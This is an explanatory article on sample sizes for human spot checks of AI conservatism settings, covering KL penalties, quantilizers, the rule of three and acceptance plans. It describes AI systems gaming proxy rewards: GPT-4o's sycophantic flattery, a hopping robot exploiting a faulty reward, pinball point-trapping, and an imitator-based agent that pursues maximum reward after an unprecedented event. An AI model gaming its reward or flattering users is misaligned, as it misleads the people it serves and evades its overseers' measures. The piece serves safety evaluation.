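# How many human spot checks does it take to validate a conservatism setting for an AI system?

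## What is being checked when people review outputs for harm?

A conservatism setting limits how far an AI system departs from trusted behaviour in pursuit of a score. Nobody can write down a formula for good advice, so developers use a measurable stand-in, called the proxy reward, such as users' ratings or the output of a model that predicts those ratings. A system that pursues this score hard enough tends to find outputs that score well but serve people badly. A tighter setting should prevent that, and developers can check whether it does by having people read a sample of the outputs and mark the harmful ones. How many outputs they must read depends heavily on how rare the harm is and on what exactly the developer wants to know.

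On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company could count these ratings but had no measure of whether an answer was good for the person who received it. Before the launch, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose hands-on sessions the company calls spot checks, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Because those sessions were informal conversations, they produced impressions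 rather than a rate, and OpenAI gave them less weight than the quantitative results.

Training against a proxy often helps at first and does damage later. In over-optimisation, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the training reward usually keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. In a toy example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the system optimises the proxy harder, then drops to 0.40. A developer who could see the true reward would stop at the peak, but in practice the developer sees only the proxy, which keeps rising, and has to learn about real quality from people.

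### Two controls on optimisation

Most versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training assistants on people's preferences, use a penalty for drift. The system maximises

adjusted reward = proxy reward − β × KL(system ‖ base policy)

where the base policy is the trusted model or human behaviour that the system should stay close to. For a language model it is usually an earlier version of the same model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. To estimate it, as Lambert explains, a developer draws outputs from the system, takes the logarithm of each output's probability under the system, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the base policy, and averages the results. If the system always gives an answer that the base policy gives half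 the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the base policy gives that answer only once in 1,000 times, it is 6.9 nats.

The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Suppose that switching entirely to the one-in-1,000 answer would raise the proxy reward by 1 point. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.69, so the switch increases the net reward, but at β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.38 and the switch reduces it. A larger coefficient is therefore tighter. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives example values for a method that replaces each raw reward with its rank among the base policy's outputs. Training raises the probability of the top 23% of those outputs at a coefficient of 0.1, only the top 5% at 0.01, and only the top 1% at 0.001. These percentages hold for rewards on that scale, and a coefficient of 0.1 may be much looser or tighter in a system with a different reward.

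The other control is a quantilizer, which ranks the base policy's options by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random among them in proportion to how likely the base policy was to choose each one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* presents it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A rough version for an assistant with q = 0.1 would draw 100 answers from the trusted model, keep the ten with the highest scores and send one of them at random. At q = 1 the system copies the base policy, and as q approaches zero it always takes the option with the highest score. A smaller q is therefore looser, just as a smaller KL coefficient is. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, which limits the harm that the choice can add. Carey (2019) states this property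 formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

Neither control tells the developer which value to use. Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, the proxy reward favoured leaning forward, and a hopping robot trained to optimise it fully leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Staying near the base policy does not guarantee safety either. With a different proxy, the toy system in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* got worse from the start, and even a method with a strict limit on its departures ended with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. If the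 proxy is badly wrong about something the base policy already does, even a small departure is enough to cause harm, so people have to review the outputs.

### From outputs to a harm rate

Reviewers are trying to measure a harm rate, which is the share of outputs produced under stated conditions of use that are harmful by a stated definition. The same system's rate changes with the definition and the conditions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted an answer as harmful when an automated judge gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produces a rate for harmful requests, from which one can infer little about the rate in ordinary traffic.

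To estimate the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary traffic, the developer needs a random sample, in which every output has the same chance of reaching a reviewer. If 2 in 1,000 outputs in the traffic are harmful, then on average 2 in 1,000 will be harmful in such samples. This no longer holds if reviewers pick out conversations that look interesting. The developer pays for each judgment, which is one reviewer's verdict on one output.

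Whether a sampled output is harmful depends partly on which request a user happens to send and partly on which answer the system happens to give. When Angell and colleagues took a single answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, two of their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The two models would have received the same rating on a fixed list of test questions with one answer each. Random draws from live traffic reflect both kinds of chance, because each draw pairs one request with the one answer it received.

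Suppose an assistant has two settings. Setting A is looser and causes harm in 1 output in 1,000, while setting B is tighter and causes harm in 1 in 2,000. At a million outputs a day, A produces about 1,000 harmful outputs and B about 500. But if reviewers sample 1,000 outputs from each, they should expect an average of one harmful output from A and 0.5 from B. A's sample will contain more harmful outputs than B's only about 47% of the time. The samples will tie roughly 35% of the time, and the tighter setting will look worse in the remaining 18% of cases.

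Samples of this size are normal. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day.

### Certifying one setting, comparing two

A developer might check whether setting A's harm rate is below a fixed limit, which is certification, or whether setting B is safer than A, which is comparison. People switch between these questions without noticing, but answering one may not answer the other. If the limit is 1 in 500, both settings meet it, and certifying them does not show that A causes twice as much harm as B. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a comparison still shows that B is safer, but not that both settings exceed the limit.

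The questions also differ greatly in how much evidence they take to answer. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers, who have 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. Showing that the cars are 20% better, if they really are, would take more than 11 billion miles, about forty times as many.

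Part of that gap comes from the assumptions. The 275 million miles figure applies to a perfect record, the case that requires the fewest miles, and a 20% improvement is small. B's harm rate is half of A's, which is an easier difference to detect. Comparing A with B is harder in another respect, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as known, while a developer knows neither A's rate nor B's and has to sample both.

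### The terms that the counts depend on

Certification uses an upper bound, the highest harm rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The setting passes if this bound is below the limit. If reviewers read 1,000 outputs and find one harmful, the best estimate of the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The upper bound is about 4.7 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would produce at most one harmful output in 1,000 about 5% of the time. If reviewers find no harmful outputs, the upper bound is still above zero, at roughly three divided by the number of outputs. The 95% confidence means that if many developers drew samples and computed their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true harm rate.

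The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, about five in every 100 comparisons between two identical settings would produce a "significant" result. A two-sided test, the normal choice for comparing A and B, splits that 5% between the two directions because the setting that looks stricter might turn out to be more harmful.

Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. With 80% power, the common target, 80 of every 100 such studies would find the difference. The other 20 would report no significant difference between A and B, which a careless reader would take to mean that the settings are equally safe. Higher power requires more data. In Kalra and Paddock's example, 5 billion miles give a 50% chance of detecting the 20% improvement, and raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

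All of this assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the reviewer passes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines the same pair for medical tests and warns that, although both are fairly stable for a given test, the share of positive results that are correct changes with how common the condition is. This matters a great deal for rare harms. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% reads 10,000 outputs from setting A, ten of which are harmful, the reviewer would flag eight of those ten and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only eight of the roughly 108 flags would be correct, even though the reviewer judges about 99% of all the outputs correctly.

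### Why average quality is easier to measure

Developers are used to learning a lot from a few hundred ratings. This works for average quality because every output has some quality, so every judgment adds information. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, 400 judgments are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 points. But reviewers who check 400 outputs from setting A for harm have a 67% chance of finding none. The precision of an estimate of a rare rate depends on how many harmful outputs reviewers find. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, they need to find about 96 to estimate the rate to within 20%, which takes about 96,000 judgments for A and 192,000 for B.

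In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared a new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a sample of 630, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. A few hundred cases were enough to show this because OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary traffic, where it estimates that 0.05% of messages (1 in 2,000) contain signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 630 messages from that traffic would contain about 0.3 such messages on average, and even fewer that the model had answered badly.

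A high average rating also does almost nothing to rule out rare harm. Suppose that an ordinary output is rated 8 out of 10 and a harmful one is rated 1. Setting A's harmful outputs then lower its average by 0.007 points, and B's lower it by 0.0035. The difference in safety between the two settings therefore changes the average by only 0.0035 points, while the margin of error from 400 ratings is more than fifty times as large.

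## How far apart should the harm rates of two settings be?

The running example assumes that setting A causes twice as many harmful outputs as setting B, at 1,000 and 500 per million. A developer planning a review has to guess this gap to decide how many judgments to collect. If the true rates were 600 and 400 per million, the comparison would take about four times as many judgments. If the rates were equal, there would be no difference to detect.

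Theory helps us guess the gap between the two harm rates, because each control limits how much more often a system can cause harm than the base policy does. Past experiments help less, because they measured average quality.

### What a quantilizer allows

Because no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, a quantilizer's harm rate has a ceiling:

harm rate ≤ base rate / q

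Here the base rate is the base policy's harm rate, under the same definition of harm and the same conditions of use. Taylor proved a more general version of the bound. In MIRI's summary, the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of using the base policy, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. The harm rate is the expected cost when every harmful output has a cost of 1 and every harmless output has a cost of 0.

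Suppose the base policy causes harm in 1 output in 20,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then causes harm in at most 1 output in 1,000, which is setting A's rate, and one with q = 0.1 in at most 1 in 2,000, which is setting B's. For setting A, imagine ranking 20,000 answers from the base policy, one of them harmful, by proxy reward. Setting A picks at random from the top 1,000, so it sends the harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 if that answer is in the group, and never if it ranks lower.

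The actual harm rate therefore depends on where the harmful outputs fall in the ranking. If s is the share of the base policy's harmful outputs that score in the top fraction q, then

harm rate = base rate × s / q

and the rate reaches the ceiling only when s = 1. The table applies this formula to six possible rankings, with a base rate of 50 harmful outputs per million.

| Where the base policy's harmful outputs rank | Setting A (q = 0.05), harmful per million | Setting B (q = 0.1), harmful per million |
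|---|---|---|
| All in the top 5% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 60% in the top 5%, 20% in the next 5% | 600 | 400 |
| Evenly across the top 10% | 500 | 500 |
| Evenly across all ranks | 50 | 50 |
| 30% in the top 5%, 50% in the next 5% | 300 | 400 |
| All between the top 5% and the top 10% | 0 | 500 |

The running example is the first row. No ranking can make A more than twice as harmful as B, because A chooses from the better-scoring half of B's options (the top 5% rather than the top 10%). At worst, that half contains all of B's harmful options, which doubles their share. The same limit applies whenever q is halved, whatever the proxy or base rate. For these two settings, the running example gives the most favourable judgment counts.

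The first row is realistic when the proxy rewards the harm itself. For example, thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery, so flattering answers tend to score near the top. A wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary medical answer may not affect the score at all, in which case there is no gap between the harm rates, as in the fourth row. The last two rows, where the looser setting is safer, could arise if the highest-scoring answers are careful and the harmful ones are hastier and score slightly lower.

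A developer can learn something about the ranking without new human judgments. If the developer already has 100 answers from the base policy that people have judged harmful, the proxy can score them automatically. Finding 60 of them in the top 5% and 80 in the top 10% would suggest the second row, and a study planned for a twofold gap would then be much too small. However, these harmful answers are hard to collect. At a base rate of 1 in 20,000, finding 100 by random review would take about two million judgments, so the developer would have to rely on users' complaints or deliberate attacks. The harms that people report may rank differently from those that nobody notices.

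Using the ceiling also requires knowing the base policy's harm rate. To show through the ceiling that a quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer has to show that the base policy's rate is below 1 in 20,000. That takes a sample of about 60,000 outputs with no harmful ones among them, while testing the quantilizer's own outputs directly would take only about 3,000. Using the ceiling is worthwhile mainly when the base policy already has a long record, or when the developer wants one sample to cover many values of q and many proxies.

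Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. MIRI notes that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen because the limits for each choice multiply. An assistant that applies q = 0.1 to two messages in a row can make a given pair of messages up to 100 times as likely as the base policy would. If two pieces of advice are dangerous only in combination, and the base policy gives both in 1 conversation in 20,000, the assistant's ceiling is 1 in 200 conversations, ten times B's ceiling for single outputs. Reviewers who judged each message separately would miss this harm.

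Best-of-n, another common method, has a similar ceiling. The system draws n answers from the base policy and sends the one with the highest proxy reward. It can send a harmful answer only if at least one of the n is harmful, so its harm rate is at most n times the base rate. With a base rate of 1 in 20,000, best-of-20 has the same ceiling as setting A, and best-of-10 has the same ceiling as setting B. Here too, the harm rate reaches the ceiling only if the system sends a harmful answer whenever it draws one.

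### Why a KL limit allows so much more

A limit on KL divergence also implies a ceiling, but a far higher one. To derive it, sort all possible outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outputs into groups can only reduce the divergence between two distributions, so if the system is D nats from the base policy overall, it is at most D nats away when only the two groups count. With p for the system's harm rate and p₀ for the base rate, this means

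p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ D

and the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies it.

With a base rate of 1 in 20,000, even a limit of 0.1 nats permits a harm rate of about 2%, which is 400 times the base rate. At that harm rate, the first term is 0.02 × ln 400, or about 0.12, and the second is about −0.02, for a total of about 0.1. Halving the limit to 0.05 nats still permits about 1.1%. A limit above ln 20,000, or about 9.9 nats, permits any harm rate, because a system that produced only the base policy's harmful outputs would be just that far from the base policy.

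The ceiling is so high because KL divergence is an average over the system's outputs. In the 2% case, the system produces harmful outputs 400 times as often as the base policy, but they are a small share of its outputs, so they add little to the average. A quantilizer limits the increase for each output separately, which rules out a 400-fold increase unless q is 0.0025 or smaller.

The same system can therefore have two very different ceilings, depending on which fact about it the developer uses. A quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q) nats. For best-of-n, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The next table again uses a base rate of 1 in 20,000.

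| Control | KL divergence from the base policy | Ceiling from the control's own rule | Ceiling from the KL divergence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 0.05% | 29% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 3.0 nats | 0.1% | 37% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.4 nats | 0.05% | 19% |
| Best-of-20 | 2.0 nats | 0.1% | 26% |

To guarantee setting A's rate of 1 in 1,000 through KL divergence alone, a developer would need a limit of about 0.002 nats. Systems in use have diverged far more than that. Stiennon and colleagues trained three models against the same reward model with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the models ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from their base policy. If that base policy had a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, the ceilings on their harm rates would be about 45%, 96% and 100%. The real rates were presumably far lower, but the divergences are no basis for predicting the gaps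 between them.

One coefficient can also produce different distances. In the same project, with a coefficient of 0.05, the final smaller model was 18.0 nats from its base policy and the final larger model was 14.0 nats from its own. Distance is a poor guide to quality when the methods differ. At the same average proxy reward, labellers found best-of-n summaries about as good as those from models trained with a KL penalty, although the trained models had moved further from the base policy.

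What a KL penalty does to harm depends mostly on how the proxy scores it. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the system's probability for each output is proportional to

base probability × e^(proxy reward / β)

where β is the penalty's coefficient. Suppose that harmful outputs all score 0.3 points more than harmless ones. At β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of harm by e³, or about 20, which takes the base rate of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000. Raising β to 0.13 brings the multiplier down to about 10 and the harm rate to 1 in 2,000. Settings A and B could therefore be two KL coefficients that differ by only 30%.

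Doubling the coefficient to 0.2 would cut the rate further, to about 1 in 4,500. But if harmful outputs scored a full point more than harmless ones, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 would give harm rates of about 52% and 0.7%. If they scored less than harmless ones, the looser setting would be safer. Halving q can at most double the harm rate, but there is no such limit for halving a KL coefficient. A developer who has measured harm at one coefficient therefore cannot safely extrapolate even to a slightly looser one without knowing how the proxy scores harmful outputs.

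This formula describes the end point of perfect training, where all harmful outputs get one score and all harmless ones get another. Real training stops earlier and real scores vary, so the numbers illustrate how sensitive the gap can be but do not predict its size.

### When the base policy imitates people

Every ceiling so far starts from the base policy's own harm rate. The base policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and it may behave badly even if those people behave well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay very close to the model, and the model very close to the people it imitates, while the system is infinitely far from those people.

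Suppose the trusted people never give a certain dangerous answer, and the imitation gives it once in 20,000 times. The people's behaviour is 0.00005 nats from the imitation. A system that copies the imitation exactly is 0 nats from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. The quantile rule with q = 0.05 allows harm in 1 output in 1,000, but a developer who assumed that the base rate was zero because the people's rate was zero would expect no harm at any setting.

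Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One possible explanation is that people behave as usual until some unprecedented event, then pursue maximum reward. No data from before the event can rule this out, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. If this exception makes the explanation 1,000 bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of at most 2 to the power of 1,000. A system can then follow the exception while diverging from the imitator by at most about 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, over its whole lifetime. Over ten million outputs, that averages 0.00007 nats per output, far below the 0.002 nats per output that would guarantee setting A's harm rate.

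Harm can be serious even when the average is this small, because it comes after the event. Reviewers who sample outputs from before the event would see the two settings behave identically, so they could not estimate the gap afterwards. In this theory, more training data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest unprecedented event more complicated so slowly that the safe KL limit barely rises.

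It is less clear how far this applies to real models. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator and a system that can find near-optimal strategies, and Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to show the failure exactly. But they fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model, and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They do not conclude that developers should switch to another standard measure of distance. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, does worse even with a perfect imitation, because a limit of 0.01 lets a system do something 1% of the time that the trusted people never do.

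### What experiments have measured

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They varied the KL penalty and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. A little optimisation made labellers prefer the models' summaries more often. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

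The loosest model, about 250 nats from the base policy, wrote summaries that kept the rough gist of each post but buried it in broken, repetitive and often abusive language. Several of the published examples include the phrase "stubbornly postponees". Unlike a rare harm, this fault shows in almost every output, so one or two summaries are enough for a reader to see that the setting is too loose.

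Stiennon and colleagues do not state how many human comparisons they used for each point on their curve. They do report that, to train a later reward model, they collected 981 comparisons with human-written reference summaries for the model with a coefficient of 0.10, 215 for 0.07 and 208 for 0.05. If the curve uses similar numbers, its points have standard errors of roughly 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Samples of this size can detect a large fall in preference, but at setting A's harm rate, 208 summaries would most likely include no harmful one.

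OpenAI ran a similar test on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Labellers rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. Average ratings thus gave little reason to prefer either of these values, even though 0.02 is twice as tight. But their harm rates could have differed considerably. If harmful answers scored 0.03 points more than the rest, the formula for perfect training would give a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 at 0.01 and 1 in 4,500 at 0.02, again with a base rate of 1 in 20,000.

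The same labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it gave harmful advice, contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI found significant differences between its models on more common faults, such as making up facts or failing to follow the instruction, but the other categories came up too rarely for it to find significant differences. The test set had 3,196 prompts. In that many outputs, setting A would produce about three harmful answers and setting B one or two.

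Carey's three simulated tasks show that the theory of quantilizers is a poor guide to the actual gap between settings. A computer calculated the true reward in all three tasks, without human ratings, and each result comes from five training runs. In the hopping and driving tasks, a smaller q gave a higher proxy reward, as it should. The third task, a pinball game, showed no clear trend. Its proxy was the game's score, and the unwanted behaviour was trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The theory gave a performance guarantee only for pinball, yet quantilizers did best on the hopping task.

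One likely reason is the small amount of data. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the top fraction of human demonstrations, and the pinball task had only 380 demonstrations, which leaves about four games to imitate at q = 0.01. The 1/q limit applies to a quantilizer that samples exactly from the top fraction of the base policy, and Carey points out that a trained approximation can do worse. The rough method of drawing 100 answers and picking at random from the best ten avoids this problem because every answer comes directly from the base policy, so its limit of ten times the base rate holds exactly.

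Measuring quality over many settings takes a great many ratings, so some researchers have replaced human raters with a reward function. Cohen and colleagues describe a study in which Gao and colleagues designed a "real" reward function to stand in for human judgment and a simpler proxy for the system to optimise. As the system moved away from the base policy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. This method allows many more measurements than human review would, but they show how one reward function relates to another and don't measure harms that the "real" function ignores.

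The shape of that curve also makes it hard to infer a harm gap from quality. Two settings on opposite sides of the peak can have the same average quality even though one departs much further from the base policy. If harmful outputs score well on the proxy, the looser setting may cause much more harm, and comparing average ratings would show no difference.

Because there is so little evidence about rare harms, a developer can plan the study around the smallest gap that would change the decision. Suppose setting B gives slightly less helpful answers, and the developer would accept this only to prevent at least 500 harmful outputs per million. The study then needs enough judgments to distinguish a rate of 1,000 per million from a rate of 500. If the true rates were 600 and 400, the study would probably miss the difference, but the developer would have kept setting A anyway.

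## What does it show when reviewers find no harm at all?

When harm is rare, a review will often find none. A sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 61% chance of containing no harmful outputs under setting B, and about a 37% chance even under setting A. Finding no harm cannot show that the harm rate is zero, but it is evidence against a high rate, because a system that often caused harm would probably have done so in the sample.

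### The rule of three

Suppose a setting causes harm with probability p on each output, independently of the others. One output is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and a sample of n outputs is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

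p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no harm in n outputs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 outputs bounds the rate at about 1 in 100, and a clean sample of 3,000 bounds it at about 1 in 1,000 (the exact number needed is 2,995). The approximation is good even for tiny samples. With 20 outputs it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 clean reviews. If reviewers find one harmful output, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, so one harmful output in 3,000 reviews gives a bound of about 1.6 in 1,000. If they find two, the bound is about 6.3/n. Both formulas come from the same reasoning, with the chance of finding at most that many harmful outputs set to 5%.

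Some researchers instead use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound and gives an upper bound of 3.7/n for a clean sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to a model's answers to a single prompt. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of words more random. A clean sample bounds the harm rate only under the conditions in which the developer drew it, so the bound from this sample holds only at the lower temperature.

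The rule comes from medicine. Its exact origin is unknown, but it was being discussed in medical journals by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation "the method of choice" based on one such study. They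 also pointed out that a high bound from a small series does not mean the true risk is higher.

### What counts as a sample of n

The derivation assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten answers from one conversation tend to be harmful or harmless together, so they carry less information than ten answers from ten conversations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey sampling:

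effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If reviewers read 3,000 outputs, ten from each of 300 conversations, and ρ is 0.1, the sample is worth only about 1,580 independent outputs. The bound is then roughly 1.9 in 1,000, nearly twice what the rule of three gives for 3,000. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final figure.

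Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. As Kaur notes, readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a bad response but not the share of responses that were bad, even though responses are what users receive.

Even a correct bound may permit a lot of harm. An assistant that produces a million outputs a day could pass a review of 3,000 outputs with no harm found and still cause 1,000 harms a day. Angell and colleagues point out that at that volume, even a rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day on average. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million clean reviews.

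### Plans that allow some harm

Certifying a setting takes the fewest spot checks when the sample must contain no harmful outputs, but this rule often rejects settings that meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful output in 1,000 and setting B's rate is half that, so B should pass. A sample of 2,995 outputs from B contains 1.5 harmful ones on average and has none only about 22% of the time, so the developer would reject B in nearly four reviews out of five.

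Factories have the same problem when they inspect batches of goods, and they solve it with an acceptance plan. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a plan by its sample size and the number of defects allowed. Inspectors reject the batch if they find more defects than that. To allow more defects without weakening the guarantee, they have to inspect more items.

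NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* lists the multipliers for equipment tests. For 95% confidence they are 3.00 with no failures allowed, 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 16.96 with ten. The same multipliers work for rare harms, where the sample size is the multiplier divided by the limit on the harm rate. For example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 with one harmful output allowed takes about 4,740 reviews. Every plan in the table below passes a setting whose true harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 only 5% of the time.

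| Harmful outputs allowed | Outputs to review | Chance that setting B (1 in 2,000) passes | Chance that a setting at 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | over 99% |
| 20 | 29,060 | 94% | over 99% |

To pass setting B about 80% of the time, the developer needs a plan that reviews 19,440 outputs, six and a half times as many as the clean-sample plan, and allows up to 12 harmful ones. The larger sample helps because chance matters less in it. In 19,440 outputs, B produces an average of 9.7 harmful ones and a setting at the limit produces 19.4, so a cut-off of 12 separates them fairly well. In 2,995 outputs, the averages are 1.5 and 3, which are too close for any cut-off to separate the two settings that well.

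NIST advises raising the number of failures allowed until the test becomes too long to run, because short tests are unfair to suppliers whose equipment only just meets the standard. Allowing more failures matters less when the true rate is far below the limit. A setting with a true rate of 1 harmful output in 10,000 passes 92% of the time under a plan that allows one, so a developer who expects such a low rate has little reason to pay for 19,440 reviews. Relaxing the limit also helps. If the developer would accept 1 in 500, setting B would pass 79% of the time under a plan that allows two harmful outputs in 3,150.

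The developer has to choose the plan before the review starts, because extending the review after finding a harmful output makes it easier to pass. If the developer starts with the clean-sample plan and, after finding one harmful output, extends the review to 4,740 outputs and allows one harm, a setting exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. With a further extension to 6,300 outputs and two harms allowed, it would pass about 9.4% of the time. All these figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful output. If they miss some, the chance of passing is higher.

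### What the developer believed beforehand

When a review gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the harm rate, the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many samples. It is not the probability that this particular setting's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. To calculate that probability, a developer also needs a prior, which describes how likely each harm rate seemed before the review. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the sample to produce a posterior, which describes how likely each rate is after the review.

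Statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior for a harm rate. Beta(a, b) works like an earlier sample of a + b outputs, of which a were harmful, though a and b need not be whole numbers. After n clean reviews, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), and the average harm rate is a/(a + b + n). Beta(1, 1) treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, there is a 95% chance that the harm rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost exactly the rule of three.

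Other priors have as good a claim to neutrality as Beta(1, 1). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) shows that these priors give very different answers when the count is zero. After 3,000 clean reviews, Beta(1, 1) gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 1,000, while Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives about 1 in 1,560. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), a developer would need only about 1,920 clean reviews to reach 1 in 1,000. Both priors put half their probability on harm rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a working assistant.

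The range of plausible harm rates stays wide after reviewers find the first harmful output. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior to derive a 95% range of about 0.1/n to 4.7/n when one observation in n is positive. One harmful output in 3,000 would put the harm rate between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 640.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what people already know. Their example is a new contrast agent, which is injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with an average equal to the old risk and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022%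 and the 95% bound to 0.11%.

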